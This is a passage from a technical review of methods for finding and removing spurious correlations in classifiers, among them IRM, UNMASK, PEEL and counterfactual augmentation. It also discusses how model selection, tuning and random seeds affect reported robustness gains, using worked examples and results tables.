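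A single difficulty score may also fail to distinguish a hard core feature from an unusual spurious one. Fazla and Hashemi found that an ordinary-looking bird could get a higher difficulty score than an unusual one just because of its background. They therefore trained two models. The first favoured easy examples so that it would learn the background, and the second learned what was left, much as in a product of experts. Each model scored the difficulty of every image. The two scores separate the two kinds of difficulty only if the first model learns the background.

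### Comparing environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs training data divided into environments, such as reviews from two websites, but it doesn't assume that shortcuts are easy to learn. It looks for a representation of the input on which the same final classifier is best in every environment. A feature whose link to the label varies doesn't meet this condition, because the best way to use it differs between environments.

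Finding such a representation exactly is too difficult in practice, so researchers usually minimise an approximate loss. Let R_e be the average loss in environment e. The approximation multiplies the model's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and measures how fast each R_e would change if w did:

sum over environments of [R_e + λ · (dR_e/dw at w = 1)²]

If the derivative is zero, making the model more or less confident would not improve its predictions in that environment. Suppose there are two equally large environments. A core feature agrees with the label 75% of the time in both, while a spurious feature agrees 70% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. One model uses only the core feature and another uses only the spurious feature, each with the confidence that best fits the pooled data.

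| | Core feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, summed over both environments | 1.125 | 1.001 |
| Derivative in the first environment | 0 | 0.139 |
| Derivative in the second environment | 0 | −0.139 |
| Sum of squared derivatives | 0 | 0.038 |
| Total with λ = 10 | 1.125 | 1.385 |

ERM selects the spurious feature because it gives a lower loss. But a model using it is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so IRM adds a penalty. When the penalty weight λ is above about 3.2, the core feature has the lower total of loss and weighted penalty. If the spurious feature were 80% reliable in both environments, its penalty would be zero and IRM would select it, as ERM does.

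Dranker and colleagues tested IRM on increasingly realistic NLI data. In a toy version of the task with one-letter premises, IRM scored 100% on test data with the shortcut reversed, and ERM scored 0%. They then fine-tuned BERT on SNLI with artificial marker words that matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. On test data where the markers were always wrong, IRM scored 83.5% and ERM 79.2%, while a model trained without markers scored 88.9%. IRM reduced BERT's reliance on the markers but did not remove it, and even the model trained with ERM did not rely on them completely.

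IRM helped even less with natural shortcuts. When the shortcut was cues in the hypothesis, IRM raised accuracy on SNLI pairs that break the shortcut from 62.6% to 65.1%. But it lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 91.4% on pairs that follow the shortcut, and from 84.5% to 82.6% on the rest. When the shortcut was word overlap, the gain on MultiNLI pairs that break it was about 1.5 points, less than the variation between random seeds. With smaller training sets, some IRM runs scored near chance even on training data.

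Dranker and colleagues also used a model of the known bias to build IRM's training environments, in which that bias varied. A developer could not do this for an unknown correlation. Even so, the IRM model trained against word overlap did worse than ERM on HANS. They suggest that IRM did not learn to ignore the overlap in HANS because it differs from the overlap in the environments they built.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable result in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They compared IRM with ERM on three tasks: deciding whether an Amazon book review is helpful, assigning news articles to topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. They created shortcuts by inserting a word that depended on the label, by making a hidden factor affect both the label and the text, or by selecting examples so that a feature and the label occurred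 together more often than usual. The shortcut's strength differed between two training environments, and its direction reversed in the test set.

Each cell gives accuracy on the reversed test set, first for ERM and then for IRM.

| Origin of the shortcut | Amazon reviews | News topics | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label determines the word | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common factor | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
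| Selection of examples | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. It lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on ID data, because a shortcut is useful as long as it holds. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the shortcut fails in use. On news topics with a hidden common factor, where IRM lost the most on ID data, it would be more accurate overall only if reversed examples made up more than about a fifth of future data.

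The study also tested naturally occurring correlations. The researchers chose ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, from a collection of short biographies and sampled the data so that gender predicted profession in 99% of cases in one environment and 80% in the other. When the link was reversed at test time, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%.

The benefit was less clear when the shortcut carried meaning of its own. The researchers added one actor's name mostly to positive film reviews and another's mostly to negative ones. With λ = 10, accuracy on the shifted test data rose from 73.9% to 74.5%, and the loss caused by a misleading name fell from 18.6 to 14.6 points. With λ = 100, that loss fell to 4.9 points, but accuracy dropped to 70.4%. A developer who did not know about the names would have had no direct way to measure this trade-off.

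The contrast with the 2021 results may come partly from the models. Grunenwald and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a final linear layer, while Dranker and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT. A large network can more easily reduce the IRM penalty on its training data while still using the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they did not compare IRM with JTT or a product of experts. They also built their environments so that the shortcut's strength varied between them. A small difference was often enough for IRM to improve on ERM, but with no difference, IRM had no way to identify the shortcut.

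IRM can tolerate label errors that are equally common in every environment, which is an advantage over methods that learn from mistakes. When Grunenwald and colleagues added more label errors, ERM relied increasingly on the shortcut, while IRM's accuracy on the reversed test set changed little. The errors were equally common in both environments, so the core feature became less reliable but stayed equally predictive in both. If one hospital's labels contained many more errors than another's, the core feature's link to the label would seem to vary between the two, and IRM could penalise the feature as if it were spurious.

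### Inferring the environments

Many datasets do not record where each example came from. Environment inference methods are meant to divide the training data into environments without that information. EIIL, which Lin and colleagues tested on Colored MNIST, starts with a reference model, usually trained with ERM. It searches for the division of the training data that maximizes the reference model's IRM penalty, then trains a new model on the resulting environments.

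In the two-feature example, suppose the reference model relies only on S. The penalty is largest when one environment contains the examples where S agrees with the label and the other contains those where it disagrees. S then agrees with the label 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, while C agrees 80% of the time in both. A method such as IRM will discard S and keep C.

If the reference model relies on C instead, the same search separates the examples by whether C agrees with the label. C then looks unstable, S looks stable, and the new model learns to rely on S. Environment inference therefore assumes that the first model relies on the spurious feature, as does learning from a biased model's mistakes. This is why EIIL did well on Colored MNIST and badly on MCOLOR, which reverses the roles of colour and shape.

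## Can hidden correlations be found and edited out automatically?

Product of experts, Just Train Twice (JTT) and environment inference train against a shortcut without identifying it. Another approach uses software to look for the shortcut first:

1. Propose a feature that the model may be using, such as the background of a photograph.
2. Edit that feature in a sample of inputs without changing the correct label.
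3. Check whether the edits change the model's output.
4. If they do, retrain the model so that it stops relying on the feature, often by training it on edited inputs.

Automatic editing doesn't require anyone to describe the correlation in advance. But it needs a source of good proposed edits and a way to tell whether an edit has preserved the label, and inputs and labels alone don't provide either.

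### Finding patterns in text

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's system, applies this approach to text classifiers. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of a negation word in the hypothesis. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any input. Another language model checks the code and sends faulty code back for rewriting. UNMASK then keeps the patterns whose association with a label in one part of the data also appears in a separate part.

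On MultiNLI, this process selected ten patterns, including three measures of word overlap that correlate with entailment, and negation in the hypothesis, which correlates with contradiction.

A pattern can be associated with a label in the data without the trained classifier using it. To test whether the classifier uses the pattern, UNMASK has GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove it without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the label. UNMASK counts the classifier as using the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls clearly.

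BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of contradiction were ten times as high when it was present. A model therefore does not always use a strong correlation in its training data as a shortcut.

On two sentiment datasets, UNMASK tested 13 words and phrases that were strongly associated with a label, and removing them had almost no effect on the model's output. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the model is supposed to detect. An edit that removes "wonderful" but keeps a review positive has to leave or add other praise, so the output should barely change.

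In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. But removing a pattern also changes other things about a sentence, and UNMASK removes all the patterns it finds in a text together. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit on what each pattern contributes.

UNMASK uses the patterns in place of group labels, sorting the training examples by pattern and class and then balancing the groups. It does not train on the edited texts. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, retraining BERT's last layer on these groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% with groups labelled by hand. Replacing the patterns with the ten single words most closely associated with a label gave 64.8%. But with a product of experts, the single words did better than the patterns, at 69.3% compared with 66.0%.

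These results are weaker evidence about correlations that nobody has described. Researchers had published the overlap and negation biases in MultiNLI years earlier, and the language model that proposed the patterns may have been trained on descriptions of them. UNMASK can also find only patterns that a line of code can express, which excludes many shortcuts based on topic, style or meaning.

### The Whac-a-Mole effect

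Removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another, which Li, Evtimov and colleagues named the Whac-a-Mole effect. On UrbanCars, they measured how many percentage points accuracy drops from its in-distribution level when the background, the second object or both are unusual.

| Training method | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both are unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
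| Worst-group training, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Worst-group training, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Worst-group training, both kinds of label | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When the method had labels for only one cue, it nearly removed the gap for that cue and more than doubled the gap for the other.

Methods without group labels had the same problem. JTT's results depend on which shortcut its first model has learned when training stops. After one epoch of ERM training on UrbanCars, the first model's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the second object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. JTT with a one-epoch first model cut the background gap to 8.1 points but widened the object gap to 13.3. With a two-epoch first model, the background gap was 23.3 points and the object gap was 5.3.

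The effect also occurs with natural shortcuts. To reduce reliance on texture, Li and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on photographs repainted in other styles. Its accuracy on repainted images improved, but adding a watermark now raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, so it relied more on the watermark than before.

The paper's own method trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit, and another classifier sets how much weight each layer gets for a given image. This reduced the three UrbanCars gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but the researchers had to name the shortcuts to choose the edits.

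The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that passing a test for a known shortcut shows only that a model avoids that shortcut, and the model may have switched to an unknown one. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a method against several shortcuts at once and describes their interactions as still unknown.

### An additive rule

Alavi proposes an explanation using a linear model with one core feature and several shortcuts. A shortcut is covered if the training edits randomise it, so that it no longer predicts the label. Covered shortcuts get a weight of zero, and every other feature keeps a weight that depends on how well it predicts the label. With logistic regression on unlimited data, the latter weight is the log-odds weight from the two-feature example, so a feature with a weight of 3 is right about 95% of the time and one with a weight of 2 about 88% of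 the time.

The model classifies a group of examples correctly only if

core weight + weights of helpful uncovered shortcuts > weights of misleading uncovered shortcuts

Suppose the core feature has a weight of 3, and the background and a watermark each have a weight of 2. The table gives the margin, which is the left side of the inequality minus the right. A negative margin means a wrong answer.

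| Group | Nothing covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues helpful | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 |
| Only the background misleads | 3 − 2 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 |
| Both cues mislead | 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 |

Covering the background raises the lowest margin from −1 to 1, so the model now classifies every group correctly. But the margin falls from 3 to 1 for images where only the watermark is misleading, because the background no longer helps outweigh it.

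In this example the weakened group's margin stays positive, so the group is still classified correctly. A group becomes misclassified only if its margin was no larger than the weight of the newly covered shortcut. If the watermark had a weight of 4, covering the background would lower the weakened group's margin from 1 to −1. The margin of the group where both cues mislead would rise from −3 to −1, but that group would still be misclassified.

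Under the rule, covering another shortcut can reduce accuracy for particular groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy. The rule also implies that developers do not have to cover every shortcut. In the table, covering the background is enough because the core feature outweighs the one remaining shortcut.

### PEEL on images with two shortcuts

PEEL, the procedure Alavi derives from this analysis, applies each candidate edit to about 1,000 images and compares the average change in the model's score with the change caused by harmless edits such as flipping or cropping. If a candidate has a larger effect, PEEL checks 50 of the edited images and drops the candidate if too many no longer match their labels. It then retrains the model with an edited copy of every training image, and repeats the search until no candidate stands out.

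Alavi tested PEEL on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images and the watermark in 90%. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with empirical risk minimization (ERM), 93.4% after covering the background, 85.8% after covering the watermark and 98.2% after covering both. In-distribution accuracy hardly changed.

The Whac-a-Mole effect also appeared. Covering only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, and covering only the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. The linear model classifies either all of a group correctly or none of it, but real birds vary in how easy they are to recognise, so a smaller margin lowers accuracy by a few points.

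The effect can be much larger when many shortcuts remain. Alavi added eight artificial cues, such as a coloured border and a corner patch, to small photographs of cats and dogs. A model trained with ERM averaged 89.7% accuracy on the groups where only cues from the second set of four were misleading. Training that covered the first four cues reduced this to 47.3%. A developer who had found only those first four would have made the model far more vulnerable to the others, while a test of the known cues would have shown an improvement.

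This experiment also shows why PEEL measures scores instead of counting changed answers. When eight cues favor the same answer, changing one rarely changes the model's answer, because the other seven outweigh it. A version of PEEL that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while the version that measured scores found all eight in every run.

Improving robustness can lower in-distribution accuracy when the core feature is hard to learn. In a similar experiment with four cues, covering them all raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 70.9% but lowered in-distribution accuracy from 99.2% to 73.0%. The network had too few photographs to learn to tell cats from dogs well without the cues.

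### What wrong edits do

An edit that changes the object but keeps the old label teaches the model that the core feature is unreliable. To measure this effect, Alavi replaced the bird with one of the other type in some edited images. With only the background covered, making 5% of the edits wrong lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, below ERM's 66.5%.

The additive rule explains how so few errors can do this. If 5% of the edited images show the wrong bird, the bird agrees with the label 95% of the time and has a weight of ln 19 = 2.94. The uncovered watermark agrees 90% of the time and has a weight of ln 9 = 2.20. The rarer type of bird also makes up only 21% of the data, which biases the model against it by ln(79/21) = 1.32. When the watermark points to the wrong label on one of these rarer birds, the bird's weight of 2.94 is less than the combined 2.20 + 1.32 = 3.52 against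 it, so the model misclassifies the image.

By this calculation, the model tolerates about 3% wrong edits with the background covered and about 21% with both shortcuts covered. Accuracy broke down at roughly these rates in the experiment. Alavi first predicted limits of 10% and 50%, and added the correction for class imbalance after seeing that they were too high, so the agreement is not an independent test of the calculation.

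Automatic checks don't reliably catch wrong edits. Alavi also trained a network to generate edits, and used the CLIP model to check that the right type of bird was still visible. CLIP accepted 92% of the edits that had altered the bird. CLIP itself relied on the shortcuts, with a worst-group accuracy of 73.6% on these images. This automated search never improved on ERM by more than the variation between runs.

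### The benchmark's own tools and generated edits

The 98.2% figure depends on a ready-made list of exact edits. Alavi had assembled the images from separate birds, backgrounds and watermarks, so a program could swap any part perfectly, which is not possible with ordinary photographs.

A second version of PEEL starts without a list. It compares images the classifier got wrong, or was unsure about, with training images it classified correctly and confidently. A vision-language model captions both sets, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as that one set contains more seaside scenes. Alavi then made the edits in two ways, by having a language model match each hypothesis to one of the benchmark's own editing tools and by having an image generator repaint the relevant part of the picture.

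The table gives worst-group accuracy. The last column shows the best result among the methods that used group labels.

| Benchmark | ERM | Benchmark's own tools | Generated edits | Best with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | No tools exist | 42.8% | 89.9% |
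| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | No tools exist | 73.2% | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | No tools exist | 46.5% | 44.1% |

Someone who knew the shortcuts built the benchmark's own tools, so the results with those tools show only that software can choose the right edit from a short list, not that it can invent one. The generated edits are a fairer test for unidentified correlations. They improved on ERM on five of the six benchmarks but beat the methods that use group labels on only one. They also did worse than ShortcutProbe, an existing method that needs no group labels, on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and CelebA.

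The edits rarely damaged the object, because the generator was prevented from repainting it. More often, they failed to change the shortcut. On the three benchmarks where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits had changed the type of background, and the generator could not add or remove watermarks.

CelebA was the hardest case because hair colour and gender are visible in the same part of the picture, which makes it difficult to edit one without changing the other. In one run, the search correctly proposed that the model was using gender, but 11 of the 33 checked edits had changed the person's hair colour or identity, so the audit dropped the proposal. The two remaining proposals were beards and sports stadiums. The other two runs kept no edits and returned the ERM model.

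The choice of validation data helped the search on some benchmarks. In the balanced validation set of Waterbirds, 93% of the landbird images examined as likely failures showed landbirds on water. The version with watermarks is better evidence that the search works, because the search found both shortcuts even though at most 13% of the likely failures had an unusual background.

### Rewriting text without knowing the shortcut

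Alavi tried the same approach on BERT, training it on MultiNLI and testing it on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap. A language model rewrote training pairs in 12 ways, such as increasing or decreasing word overlap, adding or removing negation, and changing names or style. Using all 12 rewrites raised HANS accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7%. Using only the rewrites suggested by the search for hidden shortcuts gave 62.8%. That difference is within the variation across three runs, so the search had no measurable benefit.

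The search never proposed word overlap, the relevant shortcut, and mostly confirmed features of style, such as sentence complexity. Alavi suggests that neither the language model's analysis of the pairs nor the word counts captured the relation between premise and hypothesis. UNMASK, whose patterns could be code that compares the two sentences, did find word overlap in the same dataset.

Even the full set of rewrites was a poor match for HANS, since at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. A product of experts given a description of the shortcut reached 69.8%. Training length also mattered, since a run a third as long with the same 12 rewrites reached only 59.4%.

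### The record of training on counterfactual examples

Researchers had trained models on edited examples for years before these automated searches. In counterfactually augmented data, an editor usually makes a small change that reverses the label, as in the minimally revised film reviews. A model trained on both versions should learn which words determine the label, because everything else stays the same.

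The results are mixed. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding edited pairs improved accuracy on other natural language inference (NLI) datasets, but no more than adding the same number of ordinary new pairs did. The gain was associated with a greater variety of word sequences, and the edited pairs sometimes made models less robust on challenge sets. Without the comparison to ordinary new pairs, the gain would have seemed to come from the editing rather than from the additional data.

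In sentiment classification, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found that examples edited more freely by a language model improved accuracy on most out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets, and on most of these they did better than examples edited by crowd workers. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) reports that edited pairs of images and captions improved retrieval on both in-distribution (ID) and OOD data, whereas earlier studies had found that counterfactual examples can lower ID accuracy. Removing the pairs that people judged wrongly labelled made little difference, while in Alavi's experiments wrong edits did damage.

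The additive rule suggests one reason the results vary. Editors change only some features, and a model can come to rely more on the spurious features they leave unchanged. The effect of the edits then depends on whether the test set reverses a feature they changed or one they missed.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five methods on small image datasets with very strong spurious correlations. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender had helped to develop, was the most consistently effective. It makes small changes to an image until the classifier changes its answer, then adds the altered images to the training data. The validation data had the same correlation as the training data, and too few examples broke it for settings to be chosen reliably.

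### Can a dataset be balanced completely?

Randomising a feature balances the dataset with respect to it, because each of its values then occurs equally often with every label. If software could do this for every feature, no spurious correlation would remain. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing every feature is neither achievable nor desirable.

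Their argument starts with four phrases, two positive ("very good" and "not bad") and two negative ("very bad" and "not good"). Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced in the sense proposed by *Competency Problems*. A model can still memorise the word pairs. It would then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

Balancing word pairs as well as single words would require "not good" to be labelled positive as often as negative, and the model could then learn nothing about negation from such phrases. If the longest text in a dataset has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all the information about the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that any amount of balancing would remove the shortcuts and still leave the model enough information to learn the task.

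They also argue that some of these correlations are worth learning. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about a situation should assume this, but a model trained on perfectly balanced data could not. They would rather have models learn to recognise when the context is insufficient, and then decline to answer or ask the user. They accept that partial balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation.

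PEEL and UNMASK balance only selected features, so they can avoid removing the whole signal. But a person or program has to determine which features belong to the task, and the answer can vary. For example, UNMASK balanced the data with respect to negation, while one of Alavi's runs used a filter that removed negation from the list of suspected shortcuts because it classified negation as part of the task.

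## How much of a reported gain comes from tuning, selection and chance?

Developers must choose settings for every training method. For Just Train Twice (JTT), these include the number of epochs for the first model and the weight λ on the training examples that model misclassifies. Developers usually train many versions with different settings and keep the one that scores best on validation data. This step, called model selection, is a weak point when the shift is unknown, because developers have no validation data from that shift.

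Model selection can cancel the benefit of a training method. In the two-feature example, JTT's second model follows the core feature when λ is between 4.75 and 76, and its in-distribution (ID) accuracy is then 80%. With a smaller λ, it follows the spurious feature and its ID accuracy is 95%. A developer who selects λ by ID accuracy will therefore choose a value that is too small.

### Where the validation data come from

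Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who built the DomainBed suite, distinguish three selection rules for data from several domains, with one domain hidden for testing:

- *ID validation data.* The developer holds back part of each training domain, pools these parts and keeps the model that is most accurate on them. This assumes that the test data will resemble the training data.
- *A held-out training environment.* For each setting, the developer trains several models, leaving out a different training domain each time, and averages their accuracy on the omitted domains. The developer then retrains on all the domains with the best setting. This assumes that the new domain will differ from the training domains in the same way as they differ from each other.
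- *Data from the test shift.* The developer keeps the model that does best on a sample from the hidden domain. This assumes that labelled data from the shift are already available, so the shift is no longer held out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark methods, and report it only to show how much better selection could be.

The table applies these rules to the two models from the two-feature example, one following the spurious feature S and the other following the core feature.

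| Validation data | How often S agrees with the label | Shortcut model | Core model | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID data | 95% | 95% | 80% | Shortcut |
| Held-out environment, similar to the others | 90% | 90% | 80% | Shortcut |
| Held-out environment, very different | 60% | 60% | 80% | Core |
| Test shift | 50% | 50% | 80% | Core |

A held-out environment can reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation only if the correlation is much weaker there. If every hospital in the training data puts the same kind of marker on the scans of ill patients, leaving one hospital out will not reveal that a model relies on the marker.

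Teney and colleagues object to selecting models by in-distribution accuracy because it can conflict with accuracy under distribution shift, as they found on Camelyon17. When the two conflict, selecting this way discards the most robust models before anyone tests them under shift. A study that selects every model by in-distribution accuracy can therefore find no gain from a method that produced more robust models.

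### DomainBed's comparison with equal tuning

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for generalising to new domains, but tested them with different networks and selection rules, and some did not explain how they had chosen their settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with eight specialised methods on seven datasets. They used the same network for every method on a given dataset and tried 20 random settings of each method for each held-out domain. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

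The table gives average accuracy on the hidden domains. The last two columns are for Colored MNIST, where invariant risk minimisation (IRM) should have an advantage because the link between colour and label varies across environments.

| Selection rule | ERM, all datasets | Best specialised method, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID validation data | 67.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
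| Held-out training environment | 63.8% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Data from the test shift | 68.9% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM by more than one point on average under any of the selection rules. On Colored MNIST, IRM led by almost 12 points with selection on the test shift, but this lead disappeared with selection on ID data. The search had produced more robust IRM models, but selecting by ID accuracy missed them.

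Selecting models on a held-out environment did worst overall, mostly because of Colored MNIST, which has only three environments. With one reserved for testing and another for validation, each candidate model trains on a single environment, so IRM cannot compare environments.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues judged few of these datasets to be well specified, so the tie between ERM and the specialised methods does not show that all of them rely equally on shortcuts.

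Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later compared ten methods in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, selecting models on ID data. SWAD, which looks for solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely affect the loss, beat ERM by 2.0 to 3.3 points with each of three pretrained networks. Most of the other methods scored close to ERM, and some did worse.

### Group labels in the validation set

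JTT trains without group labels, but *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports choosing all of the method's settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The paper also measures the effect of choosing them by average validation accuracy instead.

They ran the same test on two other methods that train without group labels. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss on the fraction of examples with the highest loss. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to the examples the biased model gets wrong. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

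| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

JTT's worst-group accuracy fell by 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA when it was tuned on average accuracy, without validation group labels. ERM tuned on worst-group accuracy scored 72.6% and 47.2%, beating that version of JTT on both datasets. The selection metric mattered more here than the choice between ERM and JTT.

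Tuning on average accuracy usually led to weaker regularisation and longer training, which let the networks fit the rare examples without learning a rule that works on new ones. JTT's performance also depends on how long its first model trains. On Waterbirds it did well with 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside this range.

JTT can be tuned with few labels. With 119 labelled validation images from Waterbirds, it scored 86.9%, as high as with the full validation set, although it fell to 76.0% with half as many. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the developer must know about the spurious correlation and define the groups accordingly, so this kind of tuning is not possible when the correlation has not been characterised.

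Last-layer retraining uses the labels more directly. It trains a network with ERM, then retrains only the final layer on a set with equal numbers from every group. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) points out that JTT and similar methods don't use group labels in training but still tune on worst-group validation accuracy. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) treats training on the validation labels and using them for model selection as two uses of the same information. It is therefore fair to compare JTT with methods that train on those labels.

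*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still chose the final version of every model by worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without group labels. Using the same rule for every method makes the comparison fairer, but the results do not show how well any of them would do if nobody knew the groups.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a much better result with POTER, a method that uses a reference set to reweight the training examples. On Waterbirds, POTER reached 90.9% worst-group accuracy with group labels and 89.3% without using them for training or selection. But the version without labels used the whole Waterbirds validation set as its reference, and half of the birds in that set are on the unusual background. The paper limits the result to cases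 where the validation data are representative of the test data, which a developer who does not know the correlation cannot make sure of.

### A study with two validation images per group

Delzer and Bender tested methods in a setting closer to what such a developer faces. They cut eight of their nine datasets to 1,000 images each, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In one or both classes, they made the spurious feature match the label in 98% of the images, which left eight training images and two validation images in each group that broke the correlation. The ninth dataset, Follicles, has 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose size naturally correlates with their stage of growth.

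They trained one ResNet-18 network on each dataset with ERM, then tried to correct it with five methods: last-layer retraining, worst-group training, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both estimate which direction in the network's internal representation corresponds to the spurious feature. P-ClArC removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. CFKD adds edited images to the training data.

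The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups for six of the datasets. "Both" means the feature was correlated with the label in both classes, and "one" means it was correlated in only one. Squares consists of artificial images in which background brightness is the spurious feature.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Worst-group training | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
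| Squares, both | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| CelebA smiles, both | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| CelebA hair colour, both | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Camelyon17, both | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, one | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

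CFKD had the best score on six of the nine datasets, but the methods were not given equal information. CFKD needs an expert to judge whether each edit has changed the correct label, and Delzer and Bender replaced the expert with a model trained on data without the spurious correlation. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it works best on images the network has not seen, but it had to reuse training images, usually 32, most of which the network already classified correctly.

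All the methods except CFKD needed group labels, so the researchers also tried to obtain them with SpRAy, software that groups images by which parts influenced the network's answer. It gave good labels for Squares, where the spurious feature is simple, but no usable ones for hair colour, where the spurious feature is gender. Even the usable labels mostly came from clusters the researchers drew by hand, knowing which feature they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same groups.

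If a group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one more correct answer raises the average over four groups by 12.5 points. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, and each produces a model that classifies 30% of a rare group correctly. Each model has a 9% chance of getting both validation images right. If the models' errors are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one of the 20 scores 100% on that group's validation images.

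The experiments show the same problem. On Follicles, the selected P-ClArC model scored 76.6%, while another that differed in one setting would have scored 81.1%. On the CelebA smiles dataset, RR-ClArC fell from 68.7% with the true labels to 57.0% with SpRAy's labels. One of its 20 best candidates by validation score would have done about as well as the model selected with true labels, but a worse one scored higher on the mislabelled validation images.

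Even correct group labels do not guarantee good model selection. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), which studies learning across many groups, recommends tuning on the worst group only when there are enough validation data. In its small-sample experiments, tuning on the worst group sometimes gave a higher worst-group loss than tuning on the total loss.

### Variation between random seeds

Two runs of the same method with the same settings can produce different models, because the random seed determines details such as the order of the training examples. The differences may barely show on ID data. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MultiNLI with a product of experts, using three seeds. The standard deviation between runs was 0.3 points on MultiNLI but 18.9 points on the lexical overlap pairs in HANS where the shortcut fails, so they could not have used MultiNLI accuracy to pick the most robust run.

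To see what that spread means for a comparison, suppose two methods are equally good and the scores of both vary with a standard deviation of 18.9 points. The average of three runs then has a standard error of 18.9/√3 = 10.9 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of

18.9 · √(2/3) = 15.4 points

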